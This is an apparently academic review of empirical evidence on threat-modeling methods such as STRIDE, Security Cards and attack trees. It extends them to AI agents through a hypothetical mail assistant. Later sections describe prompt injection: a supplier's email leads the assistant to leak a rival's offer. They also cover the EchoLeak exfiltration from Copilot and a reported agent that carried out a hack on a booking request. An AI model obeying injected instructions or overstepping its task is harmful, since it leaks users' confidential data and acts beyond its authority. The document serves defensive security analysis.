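Evidence on attack trees comes mainly from comparisons with misuse cases. Opdahl and Sindre ran one with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. Without that assessment, a higher count is weak evidence, since drawing a tree encourages people to split one threat into several entries.

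Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014) moved the comparison from the classroom to industry in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites work by both groups of researchers as finding that attack trees allowed better analysis than misuse cases. It reports that only a few studies directly compare attack trees with other kinds of threat model.

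Other changes to the notation have made little difference to the number of threats found. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which 33 students used either ordinary misuse cases or a version that also maps them onto the system's architecture. The two groups found similar numbers of threats, though the students who used the maps found more countermeasures. In another small experiment, seven professionals worked with two libraries of reusable threat models, and the choice of library affected neither the number nor the type of threats they found.

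Even a clear advantage for one technique may not be replicated. Mbaka and Tuma cite an experiment in which a visual method of risk assessment was more effective for finding threats than a textual one, but a replication found the two methods equivalent in the quality of the threats they produced. Results vary far more between teams using the same technique than between techniques. Recall ranged from 13% to 96% among teams that used STRIDE per element, attended the same lectures and analyzed the same publishing system.

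Researchers have also tested LINDDUN, the privacy method modeled on STRIDE. *Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (2014) reports three studies of the method's correctness, completeness and productivity, and describes the results as "encouraging, overall."

Wuyts's dissertation *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (2015), based on three studies with analysts of different seniority, nevertheless lists a low completeness rate among LINDDUN's shortcomings. Wuyts proposes using the table that maps elements to threat categories as a checklist. This would help if analysts skip prompts that the method already gives them, as they seem to have done with STRIDE. A checklist cannot supply experience and expertise, however, and Wuyts, Sion and colleagues write in *Knowledge is Power* that the outcome of privacy threat modeling depends strongly on both.

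### Students and professionals

The recall figures for STRIDE all come from students. Professionals might do better, because they have seen real attacks and often know the system they are analyzing. But the students in the publishing study had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had at most two hours. People without a security background also do much of this work in industry. Tuma and colleagues cite interviews at four software organizations. Three involved developers in threat analysis, and in two of those, developers were responsible for identifying the threats.

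The automotive study by Tuma and colleagues gives a more direct answer. They later extended it to a second company, for a total of 15 participants. At the first company, a truck maker, most participants were security experts or had training in the field. The second company develops and tests autonomous driving systems. Its participants knew their system well but considered themselves security novices at best. These participants analyzed a platform that feeds simulated sensor data to driving components. At each company, one team used STRIDE and the other used eSTRIDE, its asset-first variant.

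Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall, because they had no reference list of all the threats. But each team's valid threats can serve as a reference list for the other team at the same company.

| Company and method | Valid threats | Invalid threats | Found from the other team's list | Found from the other team's high-priority threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker, STRIDE | 12 | 15 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 4 of 8 |
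| Truck maker, eSTRIDE | 13 | 0 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 4 |
| Autonomous driving, STRIDE | 40 | 12 | 14 of 32 (44%) | 4 of 15 |
| Autonomous driving, eSTRIDE | 32 | 14 | 14 of 40 (35%) | 4 of 6 |

By this measure, the professionals' recall was between 35% and 50%, close to the students' recall. The comparison is rough because two teams at the same company are both likely to find the obvious threats, which raises the figures, and analysts using eSTRIDE are supposed to skip less important parts of the system, which lowers them. Still, the results give no evidence that professionals find nearly all the threats.

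The last column is more worrying. At both companies, the STRIDE team found only four of the high-priority threats on the eSTRIDE team's list. At the truck maker, the STRIDE team had considered some of the missed threats and dismissed them, writing in one case that "Repudiation is not a problem." The number of candidates may have overwhelmed the students, but in these cases the professionals looked at the right place in the diagram and failed to think of a realistic attack.

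This is limited evidence for eSTRIDE, because each company had only one team per method and the difference could come from how well each team worked together. Some of the researchers had developed eSTRIDE, and one of them judged which threats were valid, though industry experts helped with the doubtful cases.

The novices found nearly six valid threats an hour, about twice as many as the trained teams, mainly because they spent less time discussing whether an attack was feasible. But a smaller share of the novices' threats was high-priority. Most of their invalid entries were duplicates, which a reviewer can easily remove. The companies analyzed different systems, so training may not explain all of these differences.

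Hourly figures from different studies aren't always directly comparable. Scandariato and colleagues added together the hours of all team members, while Tuma and colleagues counted the hours a team spent as a group. When rates per team-hour are divided by team size, the results of all the STRIDE experiments fall between roughly 0.5 and 2 valid threats per person-hour, for both students and professionals.

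Professionals may be better at avoiding mistakes. Tuma and colleagues cite a case study of another method in which 25 practitioners produced highly accurate results. This accuracy is closer to precision than to recall, so an accurate list can still omit threats. More recent studies have mostly scored software, as in Adamov and colleagues' 2026 comparison of two tools.

Experts also seem to cover the six STRIDE categories more evenly than non-experts, who tend to report many threats of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022, *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*). The novices at the autonomous driving company reported no threats of elevation of privilege.

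The element table contributes to this imbalance. In the mail assistant's diagram, 39 of the 49 pairs belong to the three categories that non-experts favor. Only two pairs concern elevation of privilege, including the one that should lead an analyst to prompt injection.

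## Whether different analysts report the same threats

Two teams that each find 40% of the threats to a system may have found the same threats or entirely different ones. Recall is 40% in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether one team's list is enough. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute studied this question in 2015 and 2016 with more than 250 participants.

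### Three methods on the same systems

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a study whose participants included beginners in software and security, practitioners returning to study, and professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone system or an aircraft maintenance app, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers compared the types of threat that teams reported with those that experts had identified.

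*Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016), a post that Mead co-wrote for the institute's blog, gives the fullest account of the differences between the methods.

| Method | Teams compared | Types of threat found by all teams together | Consistency between teams | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Fewer than with Security Cards | Low | Not many |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all | Low | Many |
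| Persona non Grata | 17 | A limited subset | Highest of the three | Fewer than with Security Cards |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Security Cards covered almost all the threat types only when the researchers combined the teams' results. Each team found a substantially different subset, so a company that holds one session with the cards will find only some of them. Security Cards also had more teams, which may explain some of its wide coverage, since 23 teams are more likely than 13 to find a rare threat.

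The variation among STRIDE teams is more surprising, because a checklist should lead different people to consider the same things. The threats they reported seemed to depend more on who was in the team and their experience. The blog post still recommends STRIDE for teams with little security expertise because the checklist limits false positives, but those teams may miss many threats.

The post stresses that this was "just one study" and calls for replication. Mead notes that threat types outside the experts' list may have been false positives or merely unusual.

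Professionals also report different threats. In the automotive study by Tuma and colleagues, the two teams at the autonomous driving company had 14 of 58 distinct threats in common (24%), and the overlap at the truck maker was 32%, though the teams at each company used different variants of STRIDE.

### Why the lists differ

If one analyst draws the mail assistant's memory as a separate store and another draws it as part of the agent, the second diagram has one fewer store and two fewer flows. It gives 40 element-category pairs instead of 49, and "agent memory, tampering" is not among them.

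Teams in industry often have to reconstruct the diagram before they can start. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organizations, in sectors such as energy, finance and transport, for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. The practitioners said that architectural documentation was seldom available or up to date. One preferred to invite only the architect most involved with the system, because several architects might argue at length. This saves time, but such an argument could reveal that the architects have different ideas of how the system works.

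Analysts still differ when they work from the same diagram. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (2021), Van Landuyt and Joosen gave 91 master's students and 5 experts the same diagram of a service that delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. The students already knew the system well from a course project. Each participant worked alone for two and a half hours, applying four of the six STRIDE categories and writing down the assumptions they made.

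The 640 recorded assumptions varied widely. Students used 58% of their assumptions to rule threats out, and experts used 74% of theirs. Other assumptions explained why a threat was present or how urgent it was. One assumption was that encrypted data flows made a process immune to tampering. Another was that a particular flow was unencrypted, which would let an attacker change data in transit. Two analysts who start from opposite assumptions can produce different lists of threats even if both reason correctly.

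A reader of the finished threat model often can't see why a threat is absent. About 70% of the students' assumptions stated only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted," without saying which threats it ruled out. In 14 cases, Van Landuyt and Joosen could not work out what role an assumption had played. They judged few assumptions implausible, but 23 of the 91 students made at least one implausible assumption, for example that a payslip or invoice contains nothing very sensitive.

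Participants made assumptions partly because data flow diagrams have no standard way to show defenses. Security functions that participants took to be in place accounted for 40% of the assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend system models that also include defenses, attackers and trust relationships. Their study shows how assumptions can lead to disagreement, but not how much disagreement they cause, because it did not measure how much the participants' threats overlapped.

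For the mail assistant, one analyst might assume that the agent never treats incoming mail as instructions. That assumption alone would rule out prompt injection. If the analyst doesn't write it down, a later reader can't tell whether the analyst considered the attack and dismissed it or never thought of it.

People also interpret the same prompt differently. *Where's Eve?* (Powers, Gravel and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results in which students had the most trouble with repudiation. They were confused about both what the term meant and where it applied.

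Training can make teams' threat lists more similar without making them more complete. One of the Dutch practitioners complained that teams tend to repeat the threats from worked examples, and said that in that case "you can also just give them a checklist."

The organizations that Verreydt and colleagues studied generally had no strict criteria for finishing an analysis. Sessions usually ended when nobody had new threats to suggest or when the team had covered every element. Participants also said that teams lost interest in long sessions, especially when one or a few people dominated. When suggestions stop, it may therefore be because the team is tired or has run out of threats its members know about.

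### How practitioners search

Teams in an organization that says it uses STRIDE may not follow the procedure. The Dutch practitioners mentioned STRIDE more often than any other approach, but teams did not necessarily go through the table that maps elements to categories. Several thought the exact method mattered little as long as developers thought about security at all, and participants valued the discussion more than the quality of the resulting threat model. Differences between lists matter much more when the organization relies on the list to decide what to protect than when the main purpose is to teach developers about security.

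Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, observed 12 medical device security experts, most with at least a decade of experience. Each expert thought aloud while analyzing two of three fictional devices: an insulin pump with a glucose monitor, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. The researchers provided diagrams and allowed up to 30 minutes per device, but did not prescribe a method.

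The experts switched between strategies during a session, starting sometimes from a threat and sometimes from a defense or a danger to the patient, rather than working through a list in order. Their personal experience strongly influenced what they considered, especially which defenses they proposed. They also imagined several versions of each device, depending on where a custommight install it and what stage of its life it was in. Two such experts could easily analyze the same diagram differently.

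Thompson and colleagues did not test whether this way of working finds more threats than a checklist. The setting was also artificial, since experts at work may have to follow a company procedure and can consult colleagues. But the experts often followed a use case through the system instead of examining each component separately, which could help them find failures that have no attacker. An analyst who traced a note in the mail assistant from the agent to its memory, back to the agent and into a new summary might notice that "possibly on Tuesday" could gradually become "on Tuesday."

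The experts also considered safety essential but were unsure how to fit it into methods designed for security. In a poster on the study, Thompson and colleagues recommend connecting threat modeling to existing safety processes and prompting analysts to consider harm to several patients at once.

### Agreement on severity

Two teams could list the same threats and still fix different ones if they disagree about which are serious. None of these studies measured agreement on severity, but there are reasons to expect it to be limited. Tuma and Mbaka point out that people make risk decisions under uncertainty, so their judgments may be subjective and possibly biased. One Dutch practitioner said that teams had no clear framework for rating risks, and that even with one "they would still be guessing it."

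A risk rating can depend heavily on one assumption. *Security Engineering* (2017), by Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, gives the example of someone who takes a relief drone apart and modifies its components. The risk is low if this person has to capture the drone first, because few people have the necessary skills, but it can be high if the person gets access during manufacturing. Two analysts who assumed different scenarios could therefore give the same attack opposite ratings.

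Researchers could measure this kind of agreement fairly easily by giving several analysts the same finished list of threats, asking each analyst which ones need urgent action, and calculating kappa from the answers.

### Consistency and coverage

Teams can agree closely because they all found most of the threats or because they all missed the same ones. Suppose a system has ten threats and every team finds four. If the method is perfectly consistent, all the teams find the same four and miss the same six, whereas if it is variable, each team finds a random four.

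| | Consistent method | Variable method |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of one team | 40% | 40% |
| Threats that two teams share, on average | 4 | 1.6 |
| Capture-recapture estimate at that overlap | 4 | 10 |
| Threats that three teams find together, on average | 4 | 7.8 |

A single team does equally well with either method. But the consistent method's capture-recapture estimate is 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which wrongly suggests that no threats are missing. The variable method scores lower on any measure of agreement, but its low overlap correctly indicates that many threats remain to be found.

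Persona non Grata resembled the consistent method in the institute's study, and Security Cards resembled the variable one. Persona non Grata may have been consistent because it has every analyst start with the attacker, which narrows the search. The blog post mentions the criticism that analysts who imagine a hostile government may prepare for a sophisticated attack and overlook the simple entry point that such an attacker would try first. If every team imagines the same attacker, they may all make this mistake.

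Consistency is still useful. If a method regularly misses the same types of threat, a company can learn what they are and look for them separately, which is harder when the gaps change with each team. Consistency also helps a company compare this year's threat model with last year's, because differences are more likely to come from the system than from the analysts. But agreement between analysts is reassuring only if there is also evidence that the method has high recall.

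### When pooling lists helps

The Software Engineering Institute tried combining different teams' lists of threats after finding that no individual threat model contained all the identified threats. CMU's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* explains that software grouped the threats the teams had reported, and a human analyst used the groups to build a single threat model.

In this follow-up, 108 students in two introductory security courses applied Persona non Grata to a drone scenario in teams of three or four. Before merging the results, the researchers had to sort out some entries that combined several misuse cases or did not describe a security threat. They then identified the concepts specific to drones, grouped the threats by target, displayed the ways of attacking each target, combined individual threats into new personas and checked for duplicates. In one example, several personas,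 including a vengeful engineer, a bored pilot and an activist, threatened the lead drone of a group.

The follow-up showed a way to merge lists, but it was not a strong test of whether merging improves them. Mead acknowledges that it covered only one case, that the participants were not necessarily IT professionals, and that the researchers did not evaluate the merged example quantitatively.

A simple calculation shows what pooling could achieve under ideal conditions. If each team independently has a probability p of finding any given threat, the expected share that k teams find together is:

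share found = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.4, one team finds 40% of the threats, two find 64%, three find 78% and five find 92%. Each additional team adds less than the one before. With real teams, the gain from adding more would be smaller than these figures suggest, for the same reasons that capture-recapture estimates tend to be too low.

Pooling teams' lists also combines their mistakes. Suppose each team in the ten-threat example reports four valid threats and two invalid ones that no other team reports. One team's precision is 4/6, or 67%. The pooled list from three teams has about 7.8 valid threats and 6 invalid ones, so precision falls to 57%. Someone then has to remove the invalid entries and decide which differently worded entries describe the same threat.

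The institute's hybrid method is meant to limit this problem by using Security Cards to generate many ideas and Persona non Grata to discard the weak ones. The filter could also discard real threats, so Horowitz and colleagues suggest comparing the discarded entries with a reference list. Their small drone example began with ideas ranging from shooting down the drone to tampering with it in the factory, and ended with two key threats: an attack on its navigation software and the jamming of its electronics. A later trial on a medium-sized real project was tailored to the managers' interests, so no general conclusions could be drawn from it, Mead writes in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*.

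Pooling assumptions may be as useful as pooling threats. If one team omits prompt injection because it assumes the agent never follows instructions in incoming mail, and another team lists the attack, developers can test that assumption, but only if the first team wrote it down. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording each assumption with the threats it excludes, so that a team can reconsider those threats if the assumption proves false.

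All of this reduces omissions but does little about blind spots that the teams share. Suppose the system with ten threats can also fail in five ways that the method never prompts anyone to consider. If nobody thinks of them independently, even a hundred teams will find at most 10 of the 15 failures, or 67%. The teams may also become more confident as new lists stop adding threats.

Combining methods helps only if they miss different failures. STRIDE, Security Cards and Persona non Grata prompt analysts differently, but the institute defined a threat modeling method as one "aimed at identifying attackers' abilities and goals." For the mail assistant, a pooled list from all three would probably contain more ways to steal mail than any single list. It could still omit the agent that learns to archive difficult letters, because that failure involves no attacker.

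Inviting people with different knowledge may help more than adding another team of security specialists. The hybrid method calls for users or purchasers, engineers and security experts. In the drone example, though, Horowitz and colleagues gave the local government official a low value as a participant, because the official knew about the cargo and delivery dates but not the technology. That makes sense if the goal is to list attacks, but the official may be the most likely participant to notice that a drone can work as designed and still bring flood victims the wrong supplies.

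## Attacks on AI components and the catalogs written for them

STRIDE deals mainly with attacks, so it should be better at finding prompt injection than at finding an agent that learns to archive difficult letters. But prompt injection depends on two properties of AI agents that a data flow diagram doesn't show.

### Instructions and data in one channel

A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that an agent's model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools return as one continuous sequence. Markers show where each part starts, but the model processes all the parts in the same way and is likely to follow instructions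 regardless of where they come from.

To defend against prompt injection, developers can train a model to give trusted text more weight, label untrusted text, or process untrusted text in a separate context. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that such defenses only partly reduce the risk. Shostack (2026) calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable" in *PHANTOM-B*, a guide for teams that build on language models. Separate contexts also make it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources, which is a large part of a mail assistant's job.

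In the mail assistant, the flow from the mailbox to the agent therefore carries both data and possible commands. STRIDE's element table gives this flow three categories, including tampering, which normally leads an analyst to consider whether someone could alter the mail on its way. A prompt injection works without any alteration, because the attacker's commands are already in the message when it is sent.

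The second property is that an agent has several roles at once. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a security firm's guide, says an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor. The mail assistant's agent provides a service to the user, acts as the user when it sends mail, and passes text from one correspondent to another. Drawing it as all four element types would add no new threat categories, because a process already gets all six. But analysts, who usually consider what others could do to a process, also need to consider what the agent could do to others with the user's permissions. According to Bishop Fox, some organizations start by treating their own agents as potential insider threats.

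Bishop Fox still considers STRIDE sufficient for an agent that only looks up travel information in an internal database, because replacing the agent with ordinary software would hardly change the threats. This may overrate STRIDE, since a database entry could contain an instruction to the agent.

### A path on which every element passes

Suppose a supplier competing for a contract emails the user of the mail assistant. The email asks the user to confirm a meeting and adds that the reply should quote the lowest offer received so far. The user tells the assistant to answer the morning's mail. The assistant finds a rival's offer in the mailbox and includes it in the reply.

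A reviewer who checks each step separately might find nothing wrong.

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondent to server | Is the sender genuine? | Yes, the supplier uses its own address |
| Server to mailbox | Does the message arrive unaltered? | Yes |
| Mailbox to agent | May the agent read this mail? | Yes, the user gave it access |
| Agent | Has anyone changed its code or permissions? | No |
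| Agent to server | May the agent send mail, and is the connection encrypted? | Yes |
| Server to correspondent | Does the reply reach only the addressee? | Yes |

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes an office assistant whose mail intake, document search, model and tools each pass a STRIDE review, but which discloses a confidential offer to a competitor when they work together. Schneider, who reviews such systems professionally, argues that STRIDE treats each step as a separate threat even though an attacker combines them into one chain.

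The example depends on how narrowly the reviewer interprets each check. The model in Schneider's example passes because access to it is controlled and it does not assign privileges to users. But a reviewer could reasonably read "elevation of privilege" to include an outsider making the model use somebody else's privileges, and the model would then fail. So the example shows that a STRIDE review can miss the attack, but not that every STRIDE review would.

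### EchoLeak

Schneider's main real-world example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved the message while answering a later question, it could follow the instructions and leak confidential information to an outside server without the employee clicking on anything.

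Aim Labs reported the problem privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it. The case therefore shows only what an attacker could have done.

The Copilot attack is also weaker evidence against threat modeling than it first appears. Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions, a filter for external links and limits on which servers the software could contact. It had evidently anticipated both the hidden instructions and the leak, but the researchers found a gap in each defense. A threat model that listed prompt injection would have identified the threat correctly, and Copilot would still have been vulnerable. The team may have fallen short on the last of the four questions, whether it had done a good enough job, rather than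 on what could go wrong.

The attack had precedents too. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which researchers discovered in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email and sent data out through a link, though the user had to click it. In a short blog post on the day EchoLeak was announced, the programmer Simon Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products (Willison, 2025). Reddy and Gujral, by contrast, write that people had considered such attacks largely theoretical until then. But the technique was already public, so its novelty would not explain why an analyst omitted it in 2025.

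### Classifying an attack and finding one

Data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a model's training data, can be classed as tampering, one of the threat categories in STRIDE. Critics often say that STRIDE fails for AI, and Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that it lacks the scope for threats unique to AI, citing data poisoning as an example.

Prompt injection also fits STRIDE, but people disagree about which category it belongs in. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists it under both spoofing and tampering. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, classifies it as tampering. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) put it under elevation of privilege in *STRIDE-AI*. The official record of EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has "Information Disclosure" in its title.

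That makes four of the six categories, so the attack's fit with STRIDE is weak evidence that STRIDE would have led an analyst to it. In PHANTOM-B, Shostack separates classifying threats from finding them. Its eight headings include prompt injection and over-reliance on the model, and Shostack advises analysts to use them "as prompts, rather than categories," working from a general threat to specific instances. Shostack warns that someone who starts with a specific threat may have trouble finding the right heading for it. Shostack has taught STRIDE for many years but concedes in the guide that STRIDE may not always cover the threats unique to language models.

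Official records have the same problem with classification. An earlier version of the EchoLeak entry, preserved in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the weakness as command injection, while the current version lists the broader class of injection. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. They agreed on how easy the attack was to carry out but disagreed mainly about whether it affected anything beyond the vulnerable component, which is hard to settle when the component is an assistant with access to everything the user can read.

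A more detailed diagram might make STRIDE's categories better prompts for an analyst. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* separates out the prompt builder, which assembles the model's input, and marks a boundary where untrusted text enters it. Splitting the mail assistant's agent into a prompt builder and a model would add one process and one flow, raising the number of element-category pairs from 49 to 58. One new pair, "prompt builder, tampering," points much more directly to the supplier's message than "agent, elevation of privilege" does. However, an analyst may draw the prompt builder separately because they already know about prompt injection.

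Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz applied their adaptation of STRIDE to a chatbot that reads customers' emails. They write that it "correctly predicted" indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions arrive through a document or message rather than from the user. But researchers had demonstrated this attack in 2023, so the two were recognizing a known threat. They then tried 50 hostile prompts three times each. After they added defenses, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. This drop measures how well the defenses worked, not how many threats the method found.

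A stricter test would take analysts who don't know of any attacks published after a certain date, give them STRIDE and a diagram of an AI system, and count how many of those attacks they list. Schneider, Huang and Bishop Fox instead argue from worked examples, which show that STRIDE's prompts are vague for AI but can't show how often a good analyst using them would still have found the attacks.

### Whole paths and attack trees

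Schneider proposes applying STRIDE to the attack path instead of to each component. The analyst picks a place where outside text enters, then follows it through the agent's planning, tools and memory, and through any other agents it communicates with. At each step, the analyst considers what could go wrong and what happens if the defenses fail. This should help because, according to Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI*, failures in AI systems often occur where components meet rather than inside one of them.

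In the mail assistant, a stranger's text can influence outgoing mail by two short routes. One goes from the mailbox through the agent to the server. The other also passes through the agent's memory, so a message read today could affect a reply next week. An analyst can trace both in a few minutes. Larger systems have many more routes, and Schneider has not measured how many threats this kind of search finds or how long it takes.

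Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler check on the whole path. A system is at risk of leaking data if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The mail assistant has all three, so it fails the check even if the analyst has never thought of a message like the supplier's. Schneider recommends removing one of the three, for example by requiring the user to approve every message the mail assistant sends. The check works because Willison built knowledge of prompt injection into it. However, it covers only leaks, and a false note about invoices in the agent's memory can cost the user money without any data leaving the system.

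Attack trees can represent whole paths too. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built a tree for each of three goals an attacker might have against a healthcare assistant: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and disrupting access. They separated what an attacker needs beforehand from the attack itself and used a sequential AND node to show the order. The trees showed that many threats pass through the same few points, which helps a team decide where to put its defenses.

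But every node came from a catalog that Nagaraja and Bahsi had compiled earlier, using STRIDE, lists of known AI attacks and conventional threats, so the trees organized known threats and added no new ones. A missing branch could also mislead a team. In one simplified tree, an attacker must either be a malicious user or intercept the connection before injecting a prompt. In the mail assistant, a stranger can inject a prompt by sending an email, so a team that copied this tree without adding that branch would think the attack harder than it is.

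Analysts can miss an attack because each component looks harmless by itself. Following whole paths removes this problem, but analysts still have to know, or guess, that a sentence in an email can act as a command.

### What the AI-specific aids add

Several organizations and researchers have written this knowledge down. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. Other aids change the threat modeling method itself.

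| Aid | What it gives the analyst | Example for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI (2021) | AI-specific assets to examine, from data collection to deployment | Someone corrupts the model's training data |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalog of attackers' techniques | An analyst looks up known ways to manipulate a model |
| OWASP list for language models | Ten risks, with prompt injection first | The supplier's message |
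| OWASP list for agents | Ten risks, including goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning | The false invoice note |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system, each with its own threats | Someone tampers with the logs used to monitor the agent |

The original STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani, begins with assets such as training data and models. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the analyst considers how each asset could fail and which security property that would violate. For the mail assistant, this would bring in the training data that the diagram leaves out. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's framework, also called STRIDE-AI, keeps the six STRIDE categories but redefines each for AI. Denial of service, for example, becomes exhausting the model's computing resources.

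The OWASP lists are short enough to read at the start of a meeting, and they cover attacks that people use in practice. Microsoft (2025) says that indirect prompt injection is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company. But the lists overlap with STRIDE. Shostack points out that two separate entries on the language model list, "sensitive information disclosure" and "system prompt leakage," are both cases of STRIDE's information disclosure.

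ATLAS contains more detail, but Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz note that it has no procedure for assessing a system. Shostack rates it hard to learn and hard to use, and writes in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that resources like it favor thoroughness over speed. A thorough resource has a large literature to cover. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works that propose attacks on language models or defenses against them.

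MAESTRO's main contribution is to direct attention to parts of a system that analysts often leave out of the diagram, such as the tools for evaluating and monitoring an agent. Huang's list for the top layer alone has 13 threats, including manipulated marketplaces and agents that impersonate others. However, an analyst who works through the layers may still miss prompt injection, the most common attack. Bishop Fox lists common threats for all seven layers without naming it. It appears only in Bishop Fox's own scenario for the top layer, in which a flight vendor's website contains instructions for a booking agent to skip the approval steps.

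There is little evidence that MAESTRO finds more than STRIDE does. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to monitor a computer network. They confirmed in practice that the agent could be overloaded by replaying old traffic and that its memory could be corrupted by altering a log file. These threats correspond to two ordinary STRIDE pairs, "process, denial of service" and "data store, tampering." In 2006, Microsoft's threat trees already prompted analysts to consider replay. Zambare and colleagues say that STRIDE is inadequate for agents, but they did not have anyone apply STRIDE to their agent.

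### Three AI-aware methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues provide a more direct measurement. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight, and selected three methods designed for systems that use generative AI:

- the AI-as-a-Service framework, which lists STRIDE-based threats for data, models, processes and the environment;
- ADMIn, which concentrates on attacks against datasets, models and inputs;
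- ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that adds assets such as prompts to the diagram and draws threats from ATLAS and another OWASP resource.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied all three methods to a small or medium-sized company's system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. The system had 10 processes, 3 of them assisted by a language model, as well as 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. Ordinary STRIDE per element would give 166 pairs of elements and threat categories for this system. The researchers restricted the analysis to the processes they considered AI-aided and the flows into and out of them, then checked which risks on the OWASP list for language models each method identified.

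| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
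| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the nine applicable risks, the AI-as-a-Service framework identified three (33% recall), while ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI identified the same four (44%). Combining the methods does not raise recall above 44%, because the framework's three risks were among those four.

At least some of these gaps seem to come from the methods themselves rather than from analysts' oversights. None of the methods had catalog entries or diagram symbols for supply chain elements such as third-party software libraries, so even a careful analyst would have had no prompt to examine them. This matters for a company that, like this one, buys its language model from someone else. None of the methods identified excessive agency either, which means giving a model more freedom to act than it needs. In the mail assistant, excessive agency is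 part of the reason a misleading message can cause a leak.

Seven developers on the company's team read a report of the results, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener." The same developer said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. Catalogs of AI attacks can reduce omissions in teams that don't follow the research, even if they can't reveal attacks that nobody has described. The developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven questions, but they had only read about the methods, not used them.

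The recall figures are less precise than they look. The study covered one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which OWASP risks. They were deliberately cautious, and some of these judgments could have gone the other way. For example, the AI-as-a-Service framework got no credit for prompt injection, although it includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates outside input to change how a model behaves. A more generous scorer might have counted that as a match, raising the framework's recall to 44%. The researchers also didn't apply ordinary STRIDE, so the study cannot show whether methods adapted to AI find more than the original.

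The OWASP list is itself a catalog, so a method gets no credit for finding a real threat that fits none of the list's ten headings. The same three threat models could also have scored differently against OWASP's list for agents, which, unlike the list that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used, has separate entries for memory poisoning and cascading failures.

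## Failures with no attacker: unintended goals and emergent behavior

Most entries in the OWASP lists and ATLAS begin with someone who wants to misuse an AI system, but agents can also do harm when nobody attacks them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man's assistant carried out a hack after a harmless request to book a sold-out fitness class.

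Engineers often class failures with no attacker as safety rather than security problems, but they define the two terms differently. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese engineering terms, cites Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, in which safety concerns harm the system does to its environment and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intent, so security covers deliberate attacks and safety covers accidental or unintended behavior. These definitions can conflict. If a stranger's hidden instruction makes the mail assistant insult the user's clients, the failure concerns safety under the first definition and security under the second. If the assistant destroys its user's mail without outside interference, both definitions class that as a safety failure.

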